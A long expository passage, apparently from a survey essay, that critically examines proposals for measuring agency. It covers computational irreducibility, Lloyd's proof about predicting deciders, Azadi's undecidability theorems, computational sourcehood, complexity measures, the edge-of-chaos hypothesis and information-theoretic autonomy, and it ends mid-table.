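Wolfram gave no exact definition of irreducibility. Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye proposed one in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011). Take a function f(n), such as the nth row of a cellular automaton. Roughly, f is irreducible if every way of computing f(n) passes through approximations of f(1), f(2) and so on in order. An approximation counts if a short calculation, about as long as one average step, turns it into the exact value. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) derives from this definition that no machine computes an irreducible function faster than an efficient machine that works through the values one by one. But the cellular automata usually cited as examples are only candidates, and nobody knows how many functions satisfy the definition.

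Irreducibility may also depend on the observer's choices. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) cites evidence that it varies with how one represents a problem. The number of steps a computation needs also depends on the type of machine. A Turing machine with one tape needs about n² steps to check whether a string of n letters is a palindrome, while a machine with two tapes needs only about n.

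Even an irreducible process may be predictable in practice. Tabatabaei Ghomi points out that these definitions compare how running times grow, so they ignore constant factors. A program that runs ten times faster than another at every size can predict it, even though both running times grow at the same rate. The definitions also concern exact outcomes. Israeli and Goldenfeld merged neighbouring cells of irreducible automata into larger ones and found that the coarser pattern sometimes follows a simple, predictable rule, even for Rule 110. Most predictions about people are coarse in this way, since someone can foresee that a friend will order coffee without foreseeing the friend's nerve impulses.

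Irreducibility and randomness are different properties, as the bit-matcher shows. Copying the world bit takes one trivial step per round, and truly random errors add entropy without adding computation. If the errors come from a pseudorandom generator instead, someone who knows the seed may have to run the whole generator to predict them. A measure based on irreducibility could therefore score the pseudorandom matcher above the random one, although the two look alike from outside.

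The two chess programs illustrate another difficulty. The table of endgame moves is a shortcut for the program that searches, and such a table exists for any task with finitely many cases. Definitions based on growth avoid this problem by considering ever larger cases, but they then cannot be used to judge a creature that will face only finitely many situations in its life.

### Lloyd's proof about deciders

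Wolfram conjectured that most complicated processes have no shortcut. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, sketches a proof of the narrower claim that no single method is a shortcut for every decision-maker. Lloyd idealises a decision-maker, or decider, as a Turing machine that receives a question and either answers yes or no or runs forever. This model covers people if their brains obey laws that a computer could in principle simulate.

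Suppose first that deciders have unlimited time, and that some program correctly predicts how any decider will respond to any question. Someone could then use that program to build a contrary decider. When given a decider's description, the contrary decider predicts how that decider would respond to its own description. It answers no if the prediction is yes, and yes if the prediction is no or silence. When the contrary decider receives its own description, its response contradicts the prediction, so the prediction program can't exist. This is a version of Alan Turing's proof that the halting problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

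Real decisions have deadlines. Lloyd therefore also considers deciders with a time limit, whose silence at the deadline counts as a no. Anyone can now learn the decision by running the decider until the deadline, but no general method can always do so within the time limit:

1. Number the deciders and the questions, and make a table in which row d, column k holds decider d's answer to question k. Every yes/no rule that a machine can compute within the time limit has a row.
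2. Suppose that some method can find any entry in the table within the time limit.
3. Let decider g answer question k by finding the entry in row k, column k and giving the opposite answer.
4. Since g keeps to the time limit, it has a row of its own.
5. The entry in row g, column g must then be the opposite of itself, which is impossible.

So any general method of predicting decisions must sometimes take longer than the deciders are allowed to take. (Copying the question also takes a few steps, so a careful proof gives a slightly weaker bound.) By the same reasoning, a decider that tries to predict its own decisions needs longer to simulate itself than to decide. Lloyd concludes that people feel free because they can't know their decisions before going through the process of making them.

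The words "general" and "sometimes" limit what the proof shows. A decider that counts to a trillion and then always says yes is easy to predict for anyone who reads its program. The proof would also allow a fast method that works for every human being and fails only on artificial cases like g. Lloyd writes that predicting people's decisions takes, on average, at least as much effort as making them, but this goes beyond the proof, which gives no average. The proof also counts steps rather than seconds, so a fast enough computer could simulate a brain and announce the decision first. Lloyd also describes a human decision that was easy to predict, in which long deliberations over a restaurant menu always ended in the order Lloyd's wife expected.

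Lloyd proposes a test with four questions that a system answers about itself: whether it makes decisions, whether it uses reasoning that a computer could simulate, whether it can at least partly model itself and other deciders, and whether it can predict its own decisions. A system that truthfully answers yes to the first three and no to the last is likely to believe that it has free will. A thermostat makes decisions but fails the test because it can't model itself. A smartphone's operating system might pass if its owner can always add memory, and Lloyd doesn't think it would need to be conscious to do so. Since the test is about belief in free will, Bringsjord's objection also applies to it.

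Lloyd does not think randomness would make a decider freer. When people can't decide, they may toss a coin, but then the toss determines the outcome and they don't. A fully deterministic system could pass Lloyd's test, which counts against Chvykov's suggestion that agency requires some stochasticity.

### Azadi's undecidable agents

Lloyd explains why agents feel free, whereas Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, claims that real autonomy requires a kind of unpredictability. Azadi calls an agent autonomous if it meets three conditions:

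1. It has internal states that its immediate inputs do not fully determine, so its history and internal logic matter.
2. Its rule for changing state includes a component, g, that comes from its internal logic and lets it produce actions that outside stimuli do not fully fix.
3. It can read from its environment and write to it.

Two theorems are supposed to follow. According to Theorem 1, an autonomous agent that aims to achieve arbitrary goals must be Turing-complete, or able to run any program given enough memory. According to Theorem 2, every autonomous agent has some property P for which it is undecidable whether the agent and its environment, starting from a given state, will ever reach a state with property P.

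To prove Theorem 1, Azadi takes a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, and builds an agent from it. Each state of the machine becomes a state of the agent, the machine's rules become g, and the environment serves as the tape. For Theorem 2, P is the property that the simulated machine has halted. An algorithm that could always predict whether the agent will reach P would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

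This construction shows that at least one agent meeting the three conditions is Turing-complete, but the theorem is about all such agents. Azadi also argues by contradiction, assuming that an autonomous agent is not Turing-complete and then objecting that it can simulate a universal machine. The construction, however, established that ability only for the agent that Azadi built.

A thermostat that switches on at 19° and off at 21° is a counterexample. At 20° the heater may be on or off, depending on what happened earlier, so the thermostat has an internal state that its current input doesn't determine. This state can make it act differently at the same temperature, which seems to satisfy the second condition. The thermostat also reads the temperature and changes it. In a simple deterministic world where the room has 100 possible temperatures, the thermostat and room together have 200 possible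 states, so within 200 steps they must return to an earlier state and then repeat. Anyone can find out whether they will ever reach a given state by watching for 200 steps.

Azadi might reply that a thermostat can't achieve arbitrary goals. But if those goals include finishing any computation, Theorem 1 assumes most of its conclusion, and it is unclear which organisms would qualify. Theorem 2 as stated doesn't mention arbitrary goals, so the thermostat is still a counterexample to it.

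If an agent really is Turing-complete, some questions about its behavior are undecidable, but much of its behavior can still be predicted. A robot might take one step to the left every second while it runs a program, and stop if the program halts. No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the robot will ever stop. But running one more step of the program gives its next action, and running an hour's worth of steps gives its position in an hour. Only questions about an unlimited future are undecidable. Tabatabaei Ghomi notes that the halting problem is compatible with many methods that each predict correctly in a broad range of cases.

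Azadi's third theorem is meant to connect undecidability with irreducibility, but it relies on starting states whose own futures are undecidable, and no such states exist. A yes-or-no question about a single starting state's future has one correct answer, so either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" decides it. Only an infinite family of questions can be undecidable. A shortcut to any given future state also wouldn't contradict undecidability, because it still wouldn't show that something never happens.

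The formal definition of irreducibility in the same paper also fails. It requires the Kolmogorov complexity of a process's output, given the input, to be at least the running time minus a constant. But a short program of fixed length, containing the process's rules, can produce the output from any input. A deterministic process could therefore meet the definition only if its running time almost never exceeded some fixed limit, which excludes the long computations that the definition should capture. Azadi's claim that deterministic irreducible systems keep generating incompressible information involves the same confusion between running time and program length.

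Undecidability isn't sufficient for agency either. Rule 110 can emulate any Turing machine, so some questions about its future are undecidable, yet it has no apparent goals and no surroundings to act on. Undecidability also seems unnecessary for agency. Azadi acknowledges that the framework often assumes unlimited resources. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026) point out in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?* that every proof of undecidability in physics relies on some kind of infinity, so undecidability applies to idealised models and perhaps not to nature. If a person and their surroundings have only finitely many states, the person would not be autonomous under Theorem 2.

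Azadi also suggests a graded measure, which compares the information flowing from the agent to the environment with the flow in the other direction. In the bit-matcher, the outward flow is the same at every error rate, while the inward flow is largest for the perfect copier and zero for the coin-flipper. If autonomy means more information flowing out than in, the coin-flipper is the most autonomous version. The measure therefore gives higher scores to randomness, even though the theorems are about deterministic computation.

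### Whether a prediction has to copy the agent

In *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, Krumm and Müller (2021) agree with Bringsjord that a lack of shortcuts explains only why agents appear free. They suggest looking at what a prediction has to contain instead of how long it takes to make.

The paper's example is John, a cook who knows thousands of breakfasts. Some mornings he remembers his late wife, who was Canadian, and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. Other mornings he remembers trips to Vietnam and makes pho. In the example, physics is deterministic, and a machine scans John and his apartment in the evening. A computer locked in a safe then simulates the night and correctly predicts the omelette. If it finishes before breakfast, its owners can tell John that they knew his choice before he thought of his wife. If it finishes later, they can still say that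 the state recorded in the scan had already determined his choice and that his thoughts in the morning made no difference.

Krumm and Müller argue that John's freedom depends on whether the simulation also had to contain something that corresponds to his memory of his wife, and can't depend on which of these happens. If the computer could reach the answer by unrelated means, John has reason to worry about his freedom. But if every successful simulation must reproduce his thoughts, and John is that pattern of thoughts rather than particular atoms, then the computer predicted his choice only by running another copy of him.

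They say a process has computational sourcehood if, typically, nobody can reproduce its outputs without an almost exact copy of its relevant steps, however slowly the copy runs. Unlike irreducibility, this rules out slow predictions that work in an entirely different way. It also gives a better answer about the puppet, because a successful prediction would have to copy the mechanism that controls the strings, not the puppet.

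The conjecture is that many processes have sourcehood. Any universal Turing machine U, given a description of another machine T and an input x, produces the same output as T would. In the 2021 version, U has to simulate T step by step to do this for most machines T. Krumm and Müller later limited the conjecture to a large class of machines and to most inputs.

Textbook universal machines work this way, since a simple procedure can read T's complete state from U's tape at regular points in the run. But the conjecture covers all universal machines, and Krumm and Müller found exceptions. For example, suppose a machine computes an enormous prime number and then outputs nothing. A universal machine could recognise that machine's description and immediately give the same empty output. It could do the same for infinitely many other machines, made by adding unused states to the slow one. The conjecture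 therefore has to exclude very inefficient machines, but nobody has specified exactly which ones.

Containing a copy is also difficult to define. If any computable procedure may read T's state from U's, a machine that only counts seconds contains a copy of every computation, because the procedure can read the count and run T for that many steps itself. Limiting the procedure to time proportional to the length of its input doesn't solve this, because a clock that makes one mark per step gives it an input long enough to allow time to run T.

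Requiring the procedure to be simple in a stricter sense creates the opposite problem. Krumm and Müller describe a universal machine that simulates T step by step but encrypts the parts of T's memory that it isn't using, with a key that takes exponentially long to compute. The machine clearly contains a copy of T, but no simple procedure can read that copy. Their argument is informal and depends on several assumptions.

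Their final proposal is that the procedure should preserve structure, so that a small change in T's state corresponds to a small change in U's. This excludes the clock, at least if distance is measured by the number of differing symbols. They don't have a satisfactory general definition of a small change, and the conjecture remains unproved. They show that textbook machines make copies and that several natural definitions of a copy fail, but not that a person has sourcehood, or that any interesting process has it with respect to every universal machine.

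Even if the conjecture were proved, sourcehood would not be a measure of agency. The conjecture covers a large class of computations, probably including many that nobody would call agents, such as a long run of Rule 110. Sourcehood would be at most one ingredient, and Krumm and Müller present it as a single aspect of free agency. It also concerns machines that reproduce a process's outputs across many kinds of inputs, whereas Lloyd's wife could predict one lunch order without copying any of the deliberation behind it.

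### The view that agency is not computational

Wolfram, Lloyd, and Krumm and Müller all treat agents as computations, but the biologist Johannes Jaeger and colleagues argue that agency is not computational. They argue that an algorithm starts from a well-defined problem, with symbols and rules that somebody has already chosen. An organism first has to turn an ill-defined situation into a problem by finding out which of the countless features of its surroundings matter to it. Even bacteria do this, because they have to keep themselves alive. Jaeger and colleagues hold that no set of rules can fully capture this process.

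Azadi cites Jaeger for the claim that AI systems can't have genuine agency, however complex they are. This conflicts with the rest of Azadi's paper. The agent in the proof of Theorem 1 is an algorithm with a tape, and it is supposed to meet all three conditions for autonomy.

Some theoretical biologists describe organisms as networks of processes that continually produce their own parts, and argue that no Turing machine can simulate such a network. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands take the possibility of non-algorithmic cognition seriously, but give several reasons for caution.

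Being a computer is different from being something that a computer can model. A Watt governor, the spinning device that regulates a steam engine, doesn't calculate anything. It moves as its weights and levers make it move, yet a program can describe what it does. An organism might likewise not be a computer and still do nothing that a program couldn't reproduce. If so, the lack of a well-defined problem for a bacterium to solve wouldn't show that its behaviour is beyond computation, because a simulation of its chemistry wouldn't need one either.

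Jaeger's side could answer that a simulated bacterium isn't really keeping itself alive, and so isn't an agent even if it behaves like a real one. That position is coherent, but it makes agency depend on what a system is made of or what is at stake for it, not on limits to what algorithms can do. It would also allow a formula to measure agency, as long as the formula took these facts into account.

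Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands discuss Bittorio, a ring-shaped cellular automaton that changes its pattern when it meets certain sequences in its surroundings. The biologist Francisco Varela and colleagues used it as a minimal example of an autonomous system that gives its surroundings significance by responding to some features and ignoring others. A computer can run Bittorio in full. Bittorio seems to lack something that creatures with minds have, but Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands admit that nobody can say what. Until someone can, it is hard to argue that no algorithm could supply the missing part.

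For defenders of non-computational agency, the clearest candidate for a non-computable physical process is randomness, as in radioactive decay, because no algorithm can predict when an atom will decay. But if a decaying atom replaced the coin that drives the motor, the motor's behaviour would also be non-computable, and few people would call it an agent. Defenders therefore need a process that is neither algorithmic nor merely random, and nobody has proved that nature contains one.

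## Telling randomness, structure and long computation apart

An atom's decay is hard to predict because it is random, while a long calculation is hard to predict because nobody can finish it faster. A measure based on unpredictability should specify which it counts. Azadi wants to count the difficulty of the calculation, and claims that the history of a computationally irreducible system has a Kolmogorov complexity that grows linearly with time. Each step would then add a fixed amount of incompressible information. *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* repeats the claim as part of a definition of agency, and relies on an agent's curiosity to keep the complexity of its history growing.

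### The complexity of a deterministic history

Azadi's claim is about deterministic systems. The paper accepts that for such a system the Shannon entropy of a future state, given the starting state, is zero, but expects Kolmogorov complexity to behave differently. It doesn't, because a short program can reproduce the whole history:

1. The program contains the system's rule, which takes some fixed number of bits, c.
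2. It also contains the number of steps, t, which takes about log₂ t bits.
3. Given the starting state, it applies the rule t times and prints every state along the way.

The complexity of the history given the starting state is therefore at most about log₂ t + c. Scott Aaronson makes the same point about physical systems in *The First Law of Complexodynamics*. If a system is deterministic, the Kolmogorov complexity of its state can grow only logarithmically with time, however disordered the state looks.

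After a million steps, log₂ t is about 20 bits, and after a billion it is about 30. By contrast, a record of a million actions by a bit-matcher that errs 11% of the time has a complexity of about 500,000 bits, even given the world's bits.

*Effective complexity of stationary process realizations* (Ay, Müller and Szkoła, 2010) uses a theorem by Brudno about stationary processes, whose statistics don't change over time. If such a process isn't a mixture of different ones, the Kolmogorov complexity per symbol of almost every sequence it produces approaches the entropy rate, which is the average uncertainty about the next symbol given all the earlier ones. For such a process, Kolmogorov complexity that grows linearly with the length of the sequence means that the entropy rate is above zero. This growth comes entirely from randomness and is not evidence of computation.

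If linear growth were a condition for agency, a fair coin would meet it and every deterministic system in a deterministic world would fail. Linear growth can also result from randomness outside the system. The perfect copier would pass because it copies random bits, and a thermostat in changeable weather could pass for the same reason.

The same calculation shows how soon a deterministic process fails Azadi's formal definition of irreducibility, which requires complexity to grow as fast as running time. If c and the constant in the definition add up to 100 bits, Rule 110, which Azadi calls irreducible, can meet the requirement for at most 106 steps. A device that printed the result of one coin toss per step would continue to meet it indefinitely.

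Azadi adds that the information is new to an observer with limited resources. That is reasonable, but Kolmogorov complexity puts no limit on how long a program may run. One fix is to count only programs that finish quickly. Aaronson, in *In Defense of Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers such a limit essential for deterministic systems because they contain no true randomness. The limit matters for a single late state, because running the rule for t steps may take too long, and the shortest program that is fast enough may be much longer. It makes little difference for a complete history, because printing t states takes at least t steps, and running the rule usually takes little more.

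A time limit would matter if the record left out most of the computation. For example, a list of a chess program's moves leaves out the minutes of search before each move. Even then, a list of coin tosses would score at least as high, so a measure with a time limit would combine randomness and difficult computation in one score.

### Agency as surprise

Another proposal defines agency as a system's tendency to surprise its environment. It reverses the free energy principle, Karl Friston's theory that living things act to keep their own surprise low. Critics object that a creature that only wanted to avoid surprise would find a dark room and stay there. Under the reversed principle, such a creature has no agency, because it does nothing surprising. The argument for this definition is that an agent and its environment form a feedback loop, and information flows around the loop only while each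 can surprise the other.

The proposal counts as surprise any part of a system's output that does not follow from its input. For the bit-matcher, this is h(e), so the coin-flipper scores highest and the perfect copier scores zero. In defence of the proposal, a deterministic system without a good model of the world could plausibly keep surprising its environment only by luck, since the environment may eventually learn its patterns. But a fair coin has no model of anything, and its next toss carries one bit of surprise however long someone has watched it. In rock-paper-scissors, studying the opponent cannot make a player less predictable than rolling a die would. Surprise is another entropy measure, and needs some further condition to separate an agent from a coin.

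### Logical depth

Azadi concedes that the framework needs better ways to distinguish types of irreducibility, and suggests logical depth and effective complexity.

Logical depth measures how much computing it probably took to make an object. Bennett (2012), in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, treats the shortest program for an object as its most plausible explanation, so the program's running time corresponds to the length of the object's most plausible history. But a program only a few bits longer may run much faster, so the exact definition has two parameters. An object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps can be compressed by at least s bits. Bennett describes those s bits as ad hoc assumptions in the quicker explanation.

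A program that lists the first million cells in the centre column of Rule 30, started from a single 1, is fast but about a million bits long. A program that runs the rule needs only about 20 bits plus overhead, but direct simulation takes roughly half a trillion cell updates. Unless some other short program is much faster, the column is about that deep. A million coin tosses are shallow because the program that lists them is about as short as any that produces them. A million zeros are also shallow, because a very short program can print them immediately.

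Depth therefore measures computation rather than randomness. Bennett imagines replacing every chance event in the Earth's history with a pseudorandom one. The complex objects in that world would have very little Kolmogorov complexity but about the same depth as those in our world. A fast deterministic process also can't turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability.

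However, an object can be deep without doing anything. By Bennett's account, even a single DNA molecule contains evidence of a long history. The table of chess endgame moves is deep because it records a long calculation. The program that searches for the same moves is short and probably shallow, although it starts a long calculation whenever it runs. Bennett calls shallow objects that start long calculations "ambitious". Measuring agency by depth would rank the table above the program, but anyone who thinks agency lies in the process behind a choice would rank the program higher.

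Relative depth seems better suited to agents. One object is deep relative to another if every nearly shortest program that computes the first from the second is slow. The bit-matcher's actions are shallow relative to the world's bits at every error rate, while a long record of perfect endgame moves may well be deep relative to the positions on the board. But the table and the searcher make the same moves from the same positions, so relative depth cannot distinguish them. For both kinds of depth, proving that an object is deep is possible but takes enormous effort, and no general method can prove that an object is shallow.

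### Effective complexity

Gell-Mann and Lloyd define an object's effective complexity as the length of a highly compressed description of its regularities, leaving out whatever is random or incidental. Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008), in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*, make this exact by treating a theory of a string x as a probability distribution E over strings. A good theory has to meet two conditions:

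1. The string is typical of the theory, meaning that its probability is not much smaller than 2 to the power −H(E).
2. The theory's own complexity plus its entropy, K(E) + H(E), is at most K(x) + Δ, where Δ is a chosen tolerance.

The effective complexity of x is the smallest K(E) of any good theory. For a million coin tosses, one good theory is that somebody tossed a fair coin a million times. That theory has a million bits of entropy but takes only about 20 bits plus overhead to state, so the effective complexity is low. The Rule 30 column also has low effective complexity, because a theory that predicts exactly that column is about as short as the program that generates it. Effective complexity therefore leaves out long computation as well as randomness, though it was only intended to leave out randomness.

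Ay and colleagues prove that some strings have an effective complexity close to their own length. Any string whose effective complexity is above a certain threshold must also be astronomically deep, whereas strings below it can be arbitrarily shallow. Ordinary random sources don't produce strings with such high effective complexity. The 2010 paper shows that, if the tolerance is a small fixed fraction of n, a typical sequence of n symbols from any stationary process has an effective complexity of at most about log₂ n, or about 20 bits for a million symbols.

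The proof uses a theory in which all strings that a standard compression method can shorten to fewer than r bits per symbol are equally likely. Stating this theory requires only the method and the numbers n and r. With a suitable r, it meets both conditions even though it describes only how compressible the source's output is. Gell-Mann and Lloyd had already warned that without further conditions "every entity would come out simple", and suggested restricting the theories to reflect what is known about the object. With that restriction, the score depends partly on what the person applying the measure knows.

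### Statistical complexity

Statistical complexity measures how much memory it takes to predict a process as well as possible. Two pasts belong to the same group, or causal state, if they give the same probabilities for everything that could follow. An ideal predictor needs to remember only the current causal state. If the states occur with probabilities π(s), the statistical complexity is their entropy:

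C = −Σ π(s) log₂ π(s).

A constant sequence and a fair coin each have one causal state, so C = 0 for both. A cycle of 16 distinct symbols has 16 equally likely causal states, so C = log₂ 16 = 4 bits, although someone who knows the current symbol can predict all later ones with certainty.

A process can also combine memory with chance. For example, a source might repeatedly toss a coin and emit either one 0 or a pair of 1s. A predictor has to remember whether the source is in the middle of a pair, which is true a third of the time. The statistical complexity is therefore h(1/3) ≈ 0.92 bits, and the entropy rate is 2/3 of a bit per symbol. In *Agentic Information Theory*, Crutchfield and Jurgens (2025) use a process of this kind as one of their examples. They study agents that build the smallest optimal predictor of their surroundings and use it to interpret each observation, but take no actions.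 The statistical complexity is a property of the surroundings, so it doesn't measure how much of an agent the observer is.

The memory needed for prediction also differs from the computation needed. Suppose a counter and a pseudorandom generator each pass through 2²⁰ states before repeating. If their outputs eventually reveal the state, both have a statistical complexity of 20 bits, even if the generator does a thousand times as much computation at each step. Someone who saw only short stretches of the generator's output would probably estimate its statistical complexity as zero, because the output would look like coin tosses.

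The table compares a million symbols from each of four sources. The Kolmogorov complexities leave out the fixed overhead.

| Source | Entropy rate | Kolmogorov complexity | Logical depth | Effective complexity | Statistical complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant sequence | 0 bits | about 20 bits | low | low | 0 bits |
| Fair coin | 1 bit | about 1,000,000 bits | low | low | 0 bits |
| Cycle of 16 symbols | 0 bits | about 20 bits | low | low | 4 bits |
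| Centre column of Rule 30 | 0 bits if the rule is known, but looks like 1 | about 20 bits | probably very high | low | looks like 0 bits |

The bit-matcher's errors are random and independent, so a record of them would score low on all three measures in the right-hand columns at any error rate. Therefore, none of these measures peaks at an intermediate amount of randomness for the bit-matcher.

### Whether complexity peaks between order and randomness

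If perfect order means an entropy rate of zero, a perfectly ordered sequence can have statistical complexity above zero, as the 16-symbol cycle does. Lengthening the cycle increases its statistical complexity without limit and leaves it just as predictable. Many researchers have nevertheless expected complexity to be zero for both perfect order and perfect randomness, and highest somewhere in between. Feldman, McTague and Crutchfield (2008), in *The Organization of Intrinsic Computation*, note that some researchers made this an axiom for any measure, while others only sketched it as a curve.

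Feldman and colleagues calculated the relationship for several large families of systems instead of assuming it. In their complexity-entropy diagrams, each system is a point whose horizontal position is its entropy rate, h. The vertical position is its excess entropy, E, another name for predictive information, which is the mutual information between the past and the future. For a cycle, E equals the statistical complexity, and it is never larger for any process. (Some of their systems are patterns in space, where the two halves of the pattern replace the past and the future.)

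In several families, the most structured systems were the most predictable. The tent map is a chaotic system that repeatedly stretches and folds a line segment. At a series of special settings, its structure E and entropy rate h satisfy E = −log₂ h, so it has 4 bits of structure when the entropy rate is 1/16 and only 1 bit when the rate is 1/2. In a random sample of a thousand cellular automata, structure didn't peak at intermediate entropy rates either, and the largest E at each rate fell roughly as 4(1 − h). For sources of bits in which each bit depends only on the previous two, E can't exceed 2(1 − h), because the next two bits have at most 2 bits of entropy, of which 2h is new.

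The two-dimensional Ising model is a grid of tiny magnets that tend to align with their neighbours. Nearly all the magnets point the same way when the grid is cold, and they point in random directions when it is very hot. The excess entropy was highest between these extremes, near the temperature at which the alignment breaks down, where the entropy rate was about 0.57 bits per magnet.

Structure can also stay constant while randomness rises. Consider a source that repeatedly emits fifteen coin tosses and then a 1. Its entropy rate h is 15/16 of a bit, close to the maximum, but it still has 4 bits of structure E because a long enough record reveals the position in the cycle. Feldman and colleagues describe a family of such sources. If b of the p positions in the cycle are coin tosses, then E = log₂ p and h = b/p. E stays the same as more positions become random, and drops to zero only when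 all of them are random.

Feldman and colleagues conclude that there is no universal curve. Even within one class of systems, the shape of the diagram depends on which parameters someone varies and how they sample them. Likewise, anyone who claims that agency peaks at an intermediate amount of randomness has to specify which systems they mean and what they are changing to make those systems more random.

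Complexity may also rise and then fall as a system becomes more disordered. When milk mixes with coffee, entropy keeps rising, but the most intricate tendrils appear partway through. Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, model the mixing with a cellular automaton and propose measuring the Kolmogorov complexity of a blurred picture of the cup. Logical depth might not show the same rise. Aaronson points out that a program containing the tendrils' boundaries can fill in the particles quickly, so a cup that takes many bits to describe may still be shallow. Depth does rise and fall in some other systems, such as Bennett's example of a reversible cellular automaton that becomes shallow again after a very long time because almost all evidence of its history has disappeared.

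### The edge of chaos

The best-known version of the expected peak is the hypothesis that complex computation happens at the "edge of chaos", the transition between orderly and chaotic behaviour. Christopher Langton studied this in cellular automata using a number called λ. For an automaton with two cell states, λ is the fraction of entries in its rule table that produce a 1. He found that typical behaviour changes from orderly to chaotic as λ rises from zero, and proposed that automata capable of complex computation mostly lie near this transition.

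Norman Packard tested this with a genetic algorithm, a program that breeds new rules from the most successful existing ones. The task was to turn a whole row of 1s and 0s into whichever digit was more common at the start. At each step, a cell could be affected by only three neighbours on either side, so information had to travel along the row. The initial rules had λ values spread evenly between 0 and 1. After 100 generations, the values clustered around 0.23 and 0.83, close to the two transitions (about 0.25 and 0.80). Packard took this as evidence that evolution favours the edge of chaos when a system needs to compute.

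In *Dynamics, Computation, and the "Edge of Chaos"*, Mitchell, Crutchfield and Hraber ran an experiment similar to Packard's. They carried out 30 runs with 100 rules each, and in every generation tested the rules on 300 new rows of 149 cells. The final rules clustered around 0.43 and 0.57. Only 5 of the 3,000 were in the transition regions, compared with about two-thirds of Packard's.

The task explains why successful rules have λ near 0.5. The task is symmetric between 0s and 1s, but a rule with a much lower λ tends to remove 1s even from rows where they are in the majority. A rule that other researchers designed by hand has a λ of exactly 0.5 and did better than any evolved rule. Random mutation and recombination also push λ towards 0.5. Mitchell and colleagues suspect that Packard's clusters came from features of the original genetic algorithm, such as its much higher mutation rate and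 regular injections of new random rules.

This removed the only experimental evidence then published linking λ to computational ability, but it did not refute every version of the hypothesis. The Game of Life, a cellular automaton that can carry out any computation, does have a λ near a transition. But one example can't establish a general link, and Mitchell and colleagues complain that nobody had stated the hypothesis precisely. *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos* (Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield, 1993) also describes a biological version, in which natural selection moves organisms towards the transition if they must perform complex computations to survive. The cellular automaton experiments give that version little support, because the best λ depended on the task.

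Langton and others had also reported a sharp transition when they plotted complexity against entropy for cellular automata. Feldman and colleagues attribute this transition to the methods used. The earlier studies measured only the entropy of single cells and the mutual information between pairs of cells, which constrained the shape of the plot. They also chose automata by varying one parameter, which favoured complex ones.

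Structure, measured by excess entropy, reaches a maximum at the edge of chaos in the logistic map, which repeatedly replaces a number x with rx(1 − x). As r increases, the map settles into cycles of length 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each doubling adds one bit of excess entropy, which grows without limit as the map approaches chaos. The entropy rate stays at zero throughout the doublings and becomes positive only after chaos begins, so the maximum is at the least random end of the scale.

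## Agency as a system's determination of its own next state

Complexity measures describe the pattern in a system's behaviour but not its source. A weather vane can move in a complex pattern over a year, but all of that complexity comes from the wind. A measure of agency has to separate what the system contributes to its next state from what its surroundings contribute.

Nils Bertschinger, Eckehard Olbrich, Nihat Ay and Jürgen Jost proposed such a measure in *Autonomy* (2008). They start from a given division of the world into a system and its environment. Let S be the system's current state, S′ its next state and E the environment's current state. One can try to predict S′ from S, from E, or from both.

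### Self-prediction and closure

Self-prediction, A*, is the information that the system's current state carries about its next state:

A* = I(S′;S).

(Applied to a robot's sensor readings instead of its whole state, the same formula serves a different purpose, as a quantity for the robot to maximise.)

Conditional self-prediction, A, is what the system's current state adds for someone who already knows the environment:

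A = I(S′;S|E) = H(S′|E) − H(S′|S,E).

Bertschinger and colleagues hold the environment's past states fixed as well as its current one, but holding only the current state fixed is enough to show how the measure works.

Information inflow, I(S′;E|S), is the information the environment adds about a system's next state when the system's current state is already known. A system with no inflow is informationally closed. A pebble in a sealed box is closed because nothing reaches it, but a shore crab could be closed and still carry information about its environment. Suppose the crab's internal clock keeps perfect time with a tide that alternates between high and low. For someone who can read the clock, looking at the sea adds nothing to a prediction of the clock's next state, so the inflow is zero even though the clock carries one bit of information about the tide.

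Bertschinger and Olbrich called this non-trivial closure and measured it by

NTIC = I(S′;E) − I(S′;E|S) = A* − A,

which is one bit for the crab's clock and zero for the pebble. They suggested that it captures how far a system models its environment, whatever the system looks like inside. Biehl and Kanai (2020), in *Non-trivial informational closure of a Bayesian hyperparameter*, examine this idea in a case where there clearly is a model, a statistical learner that updates its beliefs about a random source as data arrive. But a high value doesn't guarantee a model. Two wall clocks that show the same hour each have a non-trivial closure of log₂ 12 ≈ 3.6 bits with respect to the other, and neither models the other in any useful sense.

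### Dividing the shared information

The choice between A* and A matters whenever the system and the environment carry the same information about what happens next. Suppose the wind blows from the east or the west, with a 10% chance of reversing each minute, and a weather vane checked once a minute always points into the wind. The vane's direction is usually the same a minute later, so A* = 1 − h(0.1) ≈ 0.53 bits. But for someone who already knows the wind's current direction, the vane's current direction doesn't improve the prediction, so A = 0. Zero seems right, because the wind determines the vane's direction.

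Suppose a switch that turns a lamp on and off reverses in 10% of minutes, for reasons internal to the switch. If the switch is the system and the lamp is the environment, the numbers are the same as for the vane. This time 0.53 bits seems right, because the lamp does not influence the switch.

Bertschinger and colleagues recommend A when the system can't influence its environment and A* when it fully controls its environment. Following this advice requires already knowing which controls which. The recorded states of the system and environment can't show this, because they are statistically identical in the two cases.

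Most interesting systems are somewhere in between. A thermostat that only compares the room temperature with 20° has A = 0, because the room temperature alone determines its next state. Its A* is above zero if a cold room tends to stay cold for a while. Some of that persistence comes from the weather and some from the thermostat's own heating, and neither measure can separate the two. A thermostat that switches on at 19° and off at 21° has a positive A because it has one bit of memory.

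Another difficulty arises when neither the system nor the environment alone is informative about the system's next state. Suppose a lamp has a button that switches it between on and off, and a visitor presses the button at random in half of all rounds. Neither the lamp's current state nor the button press alone gives any information about the lamp's next state, but together they determine it, so the information is synergistic. Here A* = 0, A = 1 bit and the non-trivial closure is −1 bit.

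Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, make the bookkeeping explicit by splitting the total information about the next state into four parts:

| Part of the information about the next state | Example | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|
| Shared: the system or the environment would supply it alone | The wind's direction and the vane's | A* |
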